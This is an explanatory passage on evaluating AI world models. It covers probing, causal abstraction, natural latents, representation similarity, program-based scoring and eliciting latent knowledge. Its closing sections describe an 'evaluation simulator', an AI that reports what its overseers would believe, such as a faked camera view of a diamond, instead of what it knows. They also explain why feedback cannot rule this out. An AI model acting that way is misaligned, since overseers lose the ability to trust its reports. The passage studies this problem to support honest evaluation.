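Zhang also pushed the activations of IRIS along the directions that the probes had found. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the network uses these directions. This is much weaker evidence than the Othello interventions, because a larger push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The test also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place.

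### When a flexible map can find any algorithm

Causal abstraction is a general method for testing what a network computes by intervening on it. The evaluator writes down an algorithm and checks whether the network reacts to changes in the same way. For the drinks machine, the algorithm would have one internal variable, the credit. Suppose one history contains a 50p coin and another contains a £1 coin. If the evaluator replaces the first history's credit with the second's in the algorithm, another 50p coin leads to a drink. The evaluator then swaps the network activations that supposedly hold the credit in the same way and checks whether the network makes the same prediction. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree.

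Networks rarely store a variable in a few dedicated units. Distributed alignment search therefore recodes all of a layer's activations with an invertible map, swaps some of the new variables, and converts the result back. It trains the map to make the network match the algorithm as often as possible. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an abstraction of one model carries over to any invertible recoding of that model. The test can therefore find the credit however the network encodes it, if the evaluator allows a wide enough range of maps.

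Accepting every invertible map makes the test worthless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a map giving perfect agreement then exists between any algorithm and any network that solve the same task. The proof makes some further assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
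- every output can be reached from some pattern of activations in every layer;
- the network's layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Because each input produces distinct activations, the map can in effect identify which two inputs are involved in a swap and send the result to whatever activations produce the output the algorithm requires. The evaluator then credits the network with computation that the map performs. Newman's objection to Russell rests on the same freedom to choose any relation.

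The researchers also trained such maps. Their main language task uses sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the milk to", which should continue with "Anna". The algorithm's single variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Among the Pythia language models they tested, the versions with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million had not. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with networks of every size, and reached 100 per cent accuracy even on networks with random weights, which contain no method for working out who received the milk.

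The accuracy of linear maps on the 410-million-parameter model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. This looks like the sensible result, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify preferring it. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task.

The theorem doesn't imply that a map is easy to find. In a simpler task, the researchers' nonlinear map failed to align a small network with an algorithm that copies its first input. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, which they attribute to the map being too small. A map for the sentence task trained on one set of names failed on sentences with different names. An evaluator can therefore catch some false matches by testing the map on kinds of input that were not in its training data.

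### Control tasks and simpler maps

Ordinary probes already had this problem, and in 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect it. The evaluator gives each kind of input a random but fixed label and trains the same type of probe to predict it. Suppose a probe reads the credit in the drinks machine correctly 95 per cent of the time. If a second probe of the same type reaches 90 per cent accuracy on the random labels, the first may have memorised the credit, but if the second reaches only 55 per cent, memorisation is a poor explanation.

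A control task does not detect a probe that computes the answer itself. The moves of an Othello game determine the board, so a powerful probe could read the moves from the activations and apply the rules. It would succeed on new games and fail on random labels, just as a probe that had found a representation of the board would. Comparing the trained network with one that has random weights is a better check, because the random network's activations also preserve information about the moves. Li and colleagues found that their nonlinear probe was wrong for at least 25.4 per cent of squares on a random network, compared with 1.7 per cent on the trained one, so it was evidently too weak to work out the board from the moves alone.

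Another remedy is to limit the probe's complexity. One can report the best accuracy at each level of complexity and see how simple a probe can be before it fails. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov instead proposed counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that is just a table of answers saves no bits, because describing the table takes as many as sending the labels. Both methods still require choosing which probes count as simple.

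Most researchers use linear maps, which assumes that networks store concepts as directions among their activations. A linear probe will miss concepts stored in other ways. Using only linear maps also makes the score depend on the network's own coordinates. If someone recoded one layer nonlinearly and adjusted the next layer to undo the change, every output would stay the same, but a linear probe that used to succeed might now fail.

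Linear maps can also find things that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but isn't connected to any later part of the network. Suppose this unit's value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the value along a different direction, which controls the verb, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural.

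A map can recode these two numbers as their sum and difference, as in the example of the cup. "The man next to the counter" has a sum of −3 and a difference of −1, and "the woman next to the counter" has a sum of 1 and a difference of 3. Replacing only the man's sum with the woman's gives a sum of 1 and a difference of −1. These convert back to 0 for the gender unit and 1 for the verb direction, so the model continues "the man next to the counter" with "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the added unit affects nothing when the network runs normally.

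Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It needs only one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, and trained networks can contain both without anyone adding them. The researchers report parasite features in trained models for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In their view, passing the intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for an account of a network to be faithful.

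In the invented example, an evaluator would notice that the unaltered model outputs "the woman is". The mistake is harder to spot if the proposed algorithm gives the right outputs in normal use and is wrong only about the intermediate steps. In that case, an evaluator could check whether the direction that identifies the input by itself affects the output.

### Whether a correction lasts

In a rollout, a correction to the model's representation of the world should carry over to later steps, just as a mistake does. If someone changes the predicted position of a ball, later frames should show it continuing from the new position. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how long such interventions last in *RolloutFaith*. They changed a world model's activations once, let it predict eight more steps without further changes, and compared the result with an unaltered rollout that had the same actions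 and random noise.

They used the world models DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM on three games. As a reference, they replaced the model's activations with those it would have computed from the real observation. They also tested ten editing methods that estimate a correction without access to those activations. One, the inverse probe, moves the activations in the direction that should make a linear probe output the correct contents of the screen. The table gives the gains in tile prediction accuracy, in percentage points, for Crafter, a survival game on a grid.

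| World model | Reference, at once | Reference, next 8 steps | Inverse probe, at once | Inverse probe, next 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 15.2 | 10.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| DreamerV3 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| STORM | 8.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The reference correction improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and game and beat the best of the ten editors in eight, though its benefit shrank over longer rollouts in five. The inverse probe had a sizeable lasting effect only for STORM on Crafter. In the other eight combinations, its average gain over the next eight steps was at most 0.2 points. Evidently, one can't always correct a variable that one can read from the activations.

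However, the editors had only 15 to 36 training examples per game. Many of their effects were too small to distinguish from zero, and 68 of 90 results were worse on the test data than on the data used to select the settings. The editors may therefore have failed because they estimated the right correction poorly, rather than because the probes had found the wrong variables.

The reference correction's success is also limited evidence about any single concept, because the correction replaces everything the chosen activations hold. Yao and colleagues traced where its effects persisted by restoring parts of each model to their unaltered values. The effects persisted mainly in the recurrent memory in DreamerV3, in both the memory and the newest prediction in STORM, and mainly in the newest generated frame in DIAMOND. A correction can therefore last in DIAMOND simply because the model receives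 a better frame as input at the next step. A stricter test would change one named quantity, such as the ball's position, and check over the following steps that the ball moves correctly from there and that everything it doesn't touch stays the same.

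## Comparing the concepts of different models

An evaluator can only probe a model for quantities they have already named. To compare two models without naming quantities, an evaluator can look for a translation map, a function that turns one model's variables into the other's. For example, someone who understands an old robot vacuum's floor plan could look for a function that turns a new vacuum's unfamiliar variables into that floor plan.

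### Mapping a new model's states onto an old one's

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc proposed an early method of this kind for an agent that adopts a better model but whose goal refers to the states of its old one. He assumes that both models have finitely many hidden states. Each model has a table Tˣ of transition probabilities for every action x, and a table A with the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

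The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and a map ψ in the other direction. Either map may spread one state over several, with a probability for each. The aim is for each model to be able to simulate the other. If one translates a new state into the old model, takes an action there and translates the result back, the outcome should match the new model's own prediction. The method therefore minimises

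Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ),

where 0 marks the old model, 1 marks the new one, and D adds up the KL divergences for all the states.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent's goal therefore carried over to the right end of the longer corridor.

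De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end positions, but the new middle position is recovered only 28 per cent of the time. Some loss is unavoidable because the other model has only four positions to represent five.

The names of the states don't affect the result, but the two models must share actions and sensor readings, which keep the map from swapping the left end with the right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, says it would take too much computation for large models, and gives no general condition under which a good translation has to exist.

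### Mediation and redundancy

Quine's point that theories with the same predictions can differ internally suggests that translation between them may sometimes be impossible. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that rule this out. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. For example, X₁ and X₂ could be the detailed states of two well-separated portions of gas in a container that has settled to an even temperature.

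A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Temperature approximately does this for the gas. Someone who knows the temperature would learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion by examining those in the other.

A latent variable Λ is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. It is approximately redundant if H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one observable, are each at most ε bits for some small ε. Temperature is approximately redundant because either portion of gas gives nearly the same estimate of it.

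A natural latent both mediates and is redundant, and either property is easy to get without the other. With two portions of gas, for example, a constant is redundant but explains none of the correlation between them. A full record of both portions mediates, but it can't be read from only one of them.

Wentworth and Lorell's central result is that a mediator determines any redundant latent. To see why, let M be a mediator and R a redundant latent, and fix the value of M. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal R. Suppose R takes some value with probability p. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both take that value with probability p, because they are always equal, and with probability p², because they are independent. Therefore p = p², so p is either 0 or 1, and R has only one possible value for each value of M.

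### A coin with an unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate version with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000. The batches are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias mediates between them exactly.

The redundant latent is the median of the first batch, which is in effect whichever of heads or tails came up more often. The second batch usually has the same majority. Given the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the first batch's majority averages about 0.058 bits. Nearly all of it comes from coins whose chance of heads is within about 0.03 of a half. These make up about 6 per cent of the possible coins, and each leaves up to 1 bit of uncertainty about the majority, which gives an average of roughly 0.06 bits.

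The uncertainty about the redundant latent given the mediator is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For the coin, this bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, which halves the bound to 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.04 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin, so the bias very nearly determines the majority.

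### When a translation must exist

Suppose Alice and Bob each use a latent to explain the same observables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, exactly when hers is natural.

One half of the proof follows from the previous result. Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant, so his determines hers. For the other half, Bob could use X₁ as his latent. Once X₁ is fixed, X₂ can't reveal anything more about it, so X₁ mediates. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if each observable alone determines it, which is redundancy. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information even if they encode it differently.

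*Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) describes how an evaluator could use this to study a neural network. Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same series with a large network. If a researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias, although they may also encode other things. The researcher can conclude this without training a probe on labelled biases.

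The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. They may have learned from different data, and they may disagree about the rest of the world.
- They divide the observables into the same two parts.
- Each agent's latent explains all the dependence between the parts.

How an evaluator divides the data into parts determines which concepts can be natural. Suppose a cup sits in the left half of a camera's view. Its position is redundant if X₁ and X₂ are two successive frames, but not if X₁ is the left half of the image and X₂ is the right half. Some concepts that people care about may not be natural under any division. For example, a camera image can't show whether the milk in an opaque bottle has gone off.

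The theorem also sets no limit on how complicated the translation can be. If Bob's latent were all the pixels of a video frame, the function that extracts Alice's concept would have to be a complete vision system. The translation could then do most of the computation needed to identify the concept, as with the flexible maps that align an algorithm with a random network.

### How much noise costs

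Exact natural latents are rare. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) considers a random bit and a copy of it. These could be the readings of two sensors that report whether a light is on, if the light is on half the time. If the sensors always agree, the state of the light is an exact natural latent. If the second sensor instead gives a random reading 1 per cent of the time, the mutual information, which is the average number of bits that one reading provides about the other, falls only from 1 to 0.955. But the exact natural latent disappears, because all four combinations of readings are now possible, so a function of one reading can be certain to equal a function of the other only if both functions are constant.

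A theory of shared concepts in a noisy world must therefore allow for some error, and *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how much. The redundancy error is the number of bits one observable adds about the latent once the other is known. For two Gaussian observables with correlation ρ, a latent that explains all the dependence has a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits, or 0.46 bits when ρ is 0.9. This minimum rises towards half a bit as the observables become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. A latent that leaves some dependence unexplained can have a smaller redundancy error, but for nearly identical observables the larger of its two errors is still at least about 0.2 bits.

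In Carol's experiment, a second batch of flips also adds half a bit of information. It doubles her data, which halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, a gain of ½ log₂ 2 bits however many flips each batch contains. The first 1,000 flips give her about 4.4 bits about the bias, so two people who each saw one batch would have similar but not identical estimates. An error of half a bit seems tolerable for an evaluator, but it would matter more for a concept on which each observable gave only about one bit.

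### Tiny mixtures

The translation theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that this requirement is hard to relax.

Suppose a cable carries a message of 1 million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output equals the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with the 2 million bits they are predicting. For Alice, the whole message is very nearly a natural latent. For Bob, a latent with no content is natural to within about a billionth of a bit. Their concepts therefore differ by a million bits, even though their predictions differ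 by only about 50.

*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) replies that the agents could settle such differences by experiment, since they make different predictions. This is convincing for the cable, where a single message would be enough to settle the difference. If the output matched the input, Bob's log score would be about 50 bits worse than Alice's.

The reply is less reassuring if an evaluator looks only at average accuracy. Spread over 2 million bits, a gap of 50 bits is 0.000025 bits for each bit predicted, so the two agents would appear to agree almost perfectly. The evaluator has to check the total gap, which does need to be fairly large for the example to work. With a million-bit message, Bob's error stays below 1 bit only if the agents are at least about 20 bits apart. Some disagreements, such as one about how a house would burn, are also too dangerous or expensive to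 settle by experiment.

Another possible remedy is to accept only latents that stay natural when the weights on the hypotheses in a mixture change. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) proves that such a latent is also natural for each distribution in the mixture. The post on tiny mixtures also describes a standard way to construct a natural latent, by randomly redrawing each observable given the others. It proves a limit on how far two agents' latents can differ if both agents construct them this way, but the limit gets looser as the number of observables grows.

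### Measuring the similarity of two networks

Experiments on trained networks usually compare whole layers of activations instead of testing for mediation and redundancy. One common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019. The evaluator gives both networks the same inputs and records their activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's average, the evaluator calculates

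CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high if pairs of inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other.

Suppose one network stores a cup's coordinates x and y, which vary independently and by equal amounts. The table compares this network with three others.

| What the other network stores | CKA |
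|---|---|
| x + y and x − y | 1.000 |
| x and 10y | 0.714 |
| y only | 0.707 |

CKA ignores rotations and changes in overall scale, so the recoding that made the cup hard to score doesn't affect it. But stretching along one axis does. The network that stores x and 10y has lost no information, yet it scores almost the same as one that has discarded x. A low score therefore doesn't show that two networks contain different information.

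A high score can also be misleading. If both tables contain only independent random numbers, with n inputs and p units each, CKA is about p/(n + p). With 1,000 inputs, two such tables score about 0.5 if they have 1,000 units each and about 0.8 if they have 4,000. Larger networks may therefore look more alike just because they are larger. To detect this, an evaluator can shuffle the rows of one table and see how far the score falls.

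### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, much as networks learn only from pictures and text of them.

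Huh and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision network processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each network's representations and calculated the fraction that were the same. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision networks, but the highest average was only about 0.16. Random neighbours would score about 0.01, so the overlap is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is noise or a major difference between the networks.

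*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, a 2025 paper by Jha, Zhang and colleagues, gave stronger evidence for text. They trained a translator between different models' embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent a passage. The training data never included the same passage embedded by both models. At best, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true ones, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The translator could not have memorised matching pairs, so the two sets of embeddings must have a similar overall shape. This is close to what de Blanc wanted, a map found from structure alone. But the embeddings all represented text, so the result gives little evidence about whether text models and image models converge.

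In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that a network's width and depth can inflate the similarity scores used as evidence for convergence. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with those from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence on global measures disappeared. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text still agreed to a significant extent about which items are neighbours, though not about how far apart they are. This supports a weaker hypothesis, that networks increasingly agree about which things are similar to each other.

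Even if the convergence is real, the structure of reality might not be its cause. Today's networks learn mostly from human-made photographs, text and code, and many have similar designs. They may share the concept of a cup because people photograph cups and write about them. A network trained on the movements of molecules might predict its observations very well without that concept. To test whether the structure of reality causes convergence, researchers would have to compare networks trained on data from different instruments and scales, with as little human selection as possible.

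### Features from different random seeds

Similarity scores compare whole layers, but an evaluator may want a list of individual concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to provide one. It learns to rebuild the original model's activations by adding together a few features from a long list, where each feature is a direction in activation space. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for from the inputs that activate it.

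Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, which a seed determines. If the features were the network's own concepts, different seeds should produce roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features had a match under another seed. Autoencoders that penalise the total activation of the features were more consistent across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of the most active features.

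Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), who argued that researchers should prioritize consistency, were more optimistic. They paired the features from two runs and averaged the similarity of the pairs, much as the mean correlation coefficient does for latent variables. With suitable design choices, autoencoders of the less consistent type reached an average similarity of 0.80 on language-model activations.

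The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of features and the other is an average similarity. Suppose a feature counts as matched if its similarity to its partner is at least 0.7. If every pair had a similarity of 0.69, the average would be 0.69 but the share of matched features would be zero. An evaluator who reports stability therefore has to say what counts as the same feature.

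Both studies kept the network the same and changed only the autoencoder's seed, so the differences must come from the extraction method. Comparing two models by their lists of features is therefore risky. If two lists from a single model overlap by 30 per cent, a similar overlap between lists from different models would be no evidence that the models have different concepts. Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a concept is real either, because two runs of the same method can share a bias.

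### Two models that agree and are both wrong

Suppose a fridge has one display on its door and another in a phone app, and both show whether the cooling is on. Two models explain both displays with a single latent variable, "cooling". One stores it as 1 for on and 0 for off, and the other stores it as −1 for on and 1 for off. In both models, the displays always match and the cooling is on 90 per cent of the time.

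The latent is exactly natural, because either display determines it and it explains all of their agreement. Each model's variable translates perfectly into the other's. But if the cooling is actually on only half the time, both models lose about 0.74 bits per pair of readings. This error would show up in the log score but not in a comparison of the two models.

Now suppose that both models learn the correct frequency, but the displays show only whether the motor has power, and the coolant has leaked out. Both models predict the displays perfectly and agree about when the cooling is on, but the fridge isn't cooling, and the milk in it gets warm.

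## Scoring written models and answers about hidden facts

Neither fridge model has a variable for the coolant. An evaluator who could read them as programs would notice the omission before the milk got warm. If a system's model isn't written out, the evaluator can ask the system whether the fridge is cold, but then has to decide whether to believe the answer.

### Comparing a program with a reference

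*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models turn a description of a situation into a formal world model. The models had to write each world model as a partially observable stochastic game, which specifies the players, the possible states, the actions open to each player, the probability of each move between states, and what each player observes. Five language models each wrote three programs for each of nine simple games, for a total of 135. The researchers had written a reference program for every game.

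Of the 135 programs, 134 passed a mechanical audit, which checked, for example, that each program ran and that its probabilities added up to 1. The researchers then compared each program's structure with that of the reference program. The two programs might use different names for the same player, such as "Bob" and "bidder 2", so the scoring tool first matched up their players, states and actions. It then followed both programs for up to three moves from the start.

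Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the generated program reproduces, and precision is the share of the generated program's structure that the reference also contains. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision). Only 28 programs matched the reference exactly. The programs that passed the audit had a mean F1 of 0.366 and a median of 0.178. The last column of the table gives the mean F1 from a second scoring tool, which compares collections of features instead of matching states.

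| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches (of 27) | Mean F1, second tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.52 |

Qwen ranks third with the first tool and first with the second, so the ranking depends partly on how the evaluator compares two programs.

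The language models added structure more often than they left it out. In a game with two possible bids, one of Claude's programs had four, although the case explicitly ruled out invented bids. The program had 101 states and an F1 of 0.04. A planner that used it might choose a bid that doesn't exist.

Mean F1 varied more between games than between language models, ranging from 0.095 on the hardest game to 0.634 on the easiest. Djaffal and colleagues suggest that the hard games can reasonably be formalised in several ways. All five language models may also share a weakness. Comparing their programs with each other would help, because if the programs resembled each other but not the reference, the reference would be the outlier.

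### Correct programs in a different form

Two correct programs can have different structures. For the drinks machine, a reference program needs four states, one for each amount of credit, and six transitions. Another program might track the sequence of coins the customer has inserted since the last drink. It would have seven states and nine transitions, because it would treat two 50p coins and one £1 coin as different states. Both programs allow the same sequences of coins and drinks.

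Suppose an evaluator pairs the states one to one and counts matching transitions. At most four match, so coverage is 4/6, precision is 4/9 and F1 is 0.53. A third program has the reference's four states and six transitions, plus a seventh transition that wrongly sells a drink for £1. Its coverage is 1, its precision is 6/7 and its F1 is 0.92, so it scores higher than the correct program.

Comparing what the programs do, as bisimulation does, would be fairer. It would count the seven-state program as equivalent to the reference, but not the one that sells a drink for £1. Djaffal and colleagues acknowledge that their score penalises valid differences in detail and name bisimulation as a next step. The program with four bids would still fail under bisimulation, because it lets a player do something the real game forbids.

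The researchers also tested their scoring on ten hand-written programs that should have received nearly perfect scores. Three of them got an F1 between 0.68 and 0.78. Precision was at least 0.88 for all three, but coverage was lower, at 0.53 in the worst case, so the tool evidently failed to find part of the reference's structure in them. The researchers attribute the low F1 scores to finer branching in those programs, but extra branches should have lowered precision.

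Any such comparison needs a reference, and many real situations don't have a unique one. In one of the study's scenarios, a robot that supports a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. When the prompt set the scene in India, Llama 3.3 wrote a program in which the robot could go from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. When the prompt mentioned Native Americans in the United States, its program for the same complaint had a chain of 16 states. Across the study's cultural scenarios, naming the country changed a language model's average score on an automated checklist by at most 0.02, so the checklist would have missed such differences. The researchers don't yet call these differences bias, because nobody has judged which ones the scenario justifies.

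### Scoring a program by the states it predicts

An evaluator can avoid comparing code altogether by scoring a program's predictions. OneLife, a system that Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe in *One Life to Learn*, explores a version of the survival game Crafter once, without goals or rewards, and writes down the game's laws in Python. Each law has a precondition, such as a zombie being present, and an effect, such as a probability for each of the zombie's possible moves. If several laws predict the same quantity o, the system combines them:

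p(o = v | s, a) ∝ ∏ᵢ φᵢ(o = v | s, a)^θᵢ,

where s is the state, a is the action, φᵢ is the probability that law i gives to the value v, and θᵢ is a learned weight. Suppose the only relevant law gives a zombie a probability of 0.8 of moving left and 0.2 of moving right. With a weight of 1, these are also the system's probabilities. With a weight of ½ they become 0.67 and 0.33, and with a weight of 0 the law has no influence.

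The first score, state ranking, measures whether the program can pick out the real next state. The evaluator mixes the real state with false states that break the game's rules, and the program ranks them all by probability. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the real state's rank. If the real state comes first, second and fourth in three tests, the score is (1 + ½ + ¼)/3 = 0.58. By this measure, OneLife beat an earlier system in 16 of 23 scenarios. The second score, state fidelity, measures how closely the program's generated states resemble the real ones.

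Both scores can mislead when chance is involved. If a zombie moves left half the time and right half the time, a program that gives left a probability of 0.99 can still get a perfect ranking score, because it only has to rank both legal moves above a zombie inside a wall. A program with the correct probabilities will generate a different move from the real one half the time, which lowers its fidelity. OneLife's programs output probabilities, so an evaluator could also use the log score.

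The evaluator still supplies the vocabulary. Khan and colleagues rebuilt the game to give the system everything that affects the next state, with labels such as the zombie's position. These scores therefore don't measure how accurately a system models facts that nobody recorded.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

To learn about a hidden fact, such as whether a fridge's coolant has leaked, an evaluator may have to ask the system. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define two standards for the answer. Suppose the question is about a variable Y and the system answers y. The answer is truthful if Y really is y. It is honest if no other value ŷ is more probable according to the system's own model A, given its observations o:

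Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every ŷ.

In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. If he always repeats their verdict, he is honest, but about one call in 100 is untruthful. A referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes may reject a correct report and still be honest, because he says what he believes.

An evaluator scoring a world model needs honest answers, because a wrong answer reveals an error in the model only if the system reported what the model contains. Even an answer that is honest in this sense doesn't reveal how sure the system is.

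In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to find a training method that makes a system report what it knows, however training has shaped its internals. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might have worked out that the diamond is gone, but if its training rewarded answers that people marked as correct, it may have learned to say what someone watching the camera would believe. Friedl and colleagues call a system that does this an evaluation simulator.

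### Why feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty

Friedl and colleagues represent the training environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. The variables include the system's answer and its reward. No arrow leads directly from the hidden fact to the reward, because the evaluator who gives the reward can't see that fact and can only reward answers that match their own best guess.

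This works well if the evaluator always knows the truth. A system that optimizes for the reward should then give the answer it assigns the highest probability, which is the honest one. The researchers also prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable system with enough information.

Suppose the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict. Then every system that earns the highest possible reward in all situations is an evaluation simulator, because the rewarded answer is the evaluator's guess, even when that guess is wrong.

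The impossibility theorem covers a more favourable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Suppose developers train a system on 1,000 fridges and judge its answers by the display on the door, which is right every time. An honest system and an evaluation simulator both get 1,000 answers right. Then the coolant leaks out of another fridge while its display still shows "on". The honest system says that the fridge isn't cooling and the simulator says that it is, but their answers never differed in training. A training method that doesn't favour one equally successful system over another may therefore produce either.

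The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference. Real training methods have inductive biases, so they are rarely indifferent. The bias could favour honesty, which requires a translation from the system's concepts into ours, or simulation, which requires a model of the evaluator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely either result is. It shows only that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest system, even if every piece of feedback is correct.

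The theorem also assumes that the system's model contains the same variables as the world, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Friedl and colleagues set aside what Christiano and colleagues call ontology mismatch, and they ask what honesty would mean for a question about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the system's model. By their definition, a system with no concept of coolant couldn't give an honest answer about it. This assumption limits the theorem's scope but also makes the result more worrying, because the guarantee already fails in the easier case where everyone shares the same concepts.

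### Checking answers against each other

An evaluator who can't check a system's answers against the world can still check whether they are consistent with each other. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60 per cent chance of winning an election. By those odds, a ticket that pays £1 if a given party wins is worth 60p. A forecaster who bought one ticket for each party at that price would spend £1.20 and get back at most £1, losing at least 20p. In 2024, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used such guaranteed losses to measure how inconsistent language models' forecasts were. The inconsistency scores correlated with the models' Brier scores, which measure forecasting error once outcomes are known. Inconsistency is therefore a useful early warning of inaccurate forecasts, although the correlation doesn't guarantee that any particular forecaster is accurate.

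Consistent probabilities can be badly wrong. Suppose a system gives a 99 per cent probability that a fridge is cooling, and a probability that the milk will be fresh tomorrow of 0.98 if the fridge is cooling and 0.1 if it isn't. The overall probability of fresh milk is then 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.9712, and the probability that the milk will go off is 0.0288. If the system reports exactly these figures, they will pass any consistency check, even if the fridge is broken.

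A second system assigns probability 0.2 to the milk being fresh and 0.7 to it being off. These add up to 0.9, so they are inconsistent. If the milk goes off, the second system still scores much better than the first, with a log score of log₂ 0.7 = −0.5 bits compared with log₂ 0.0288 = −5.1 bits.

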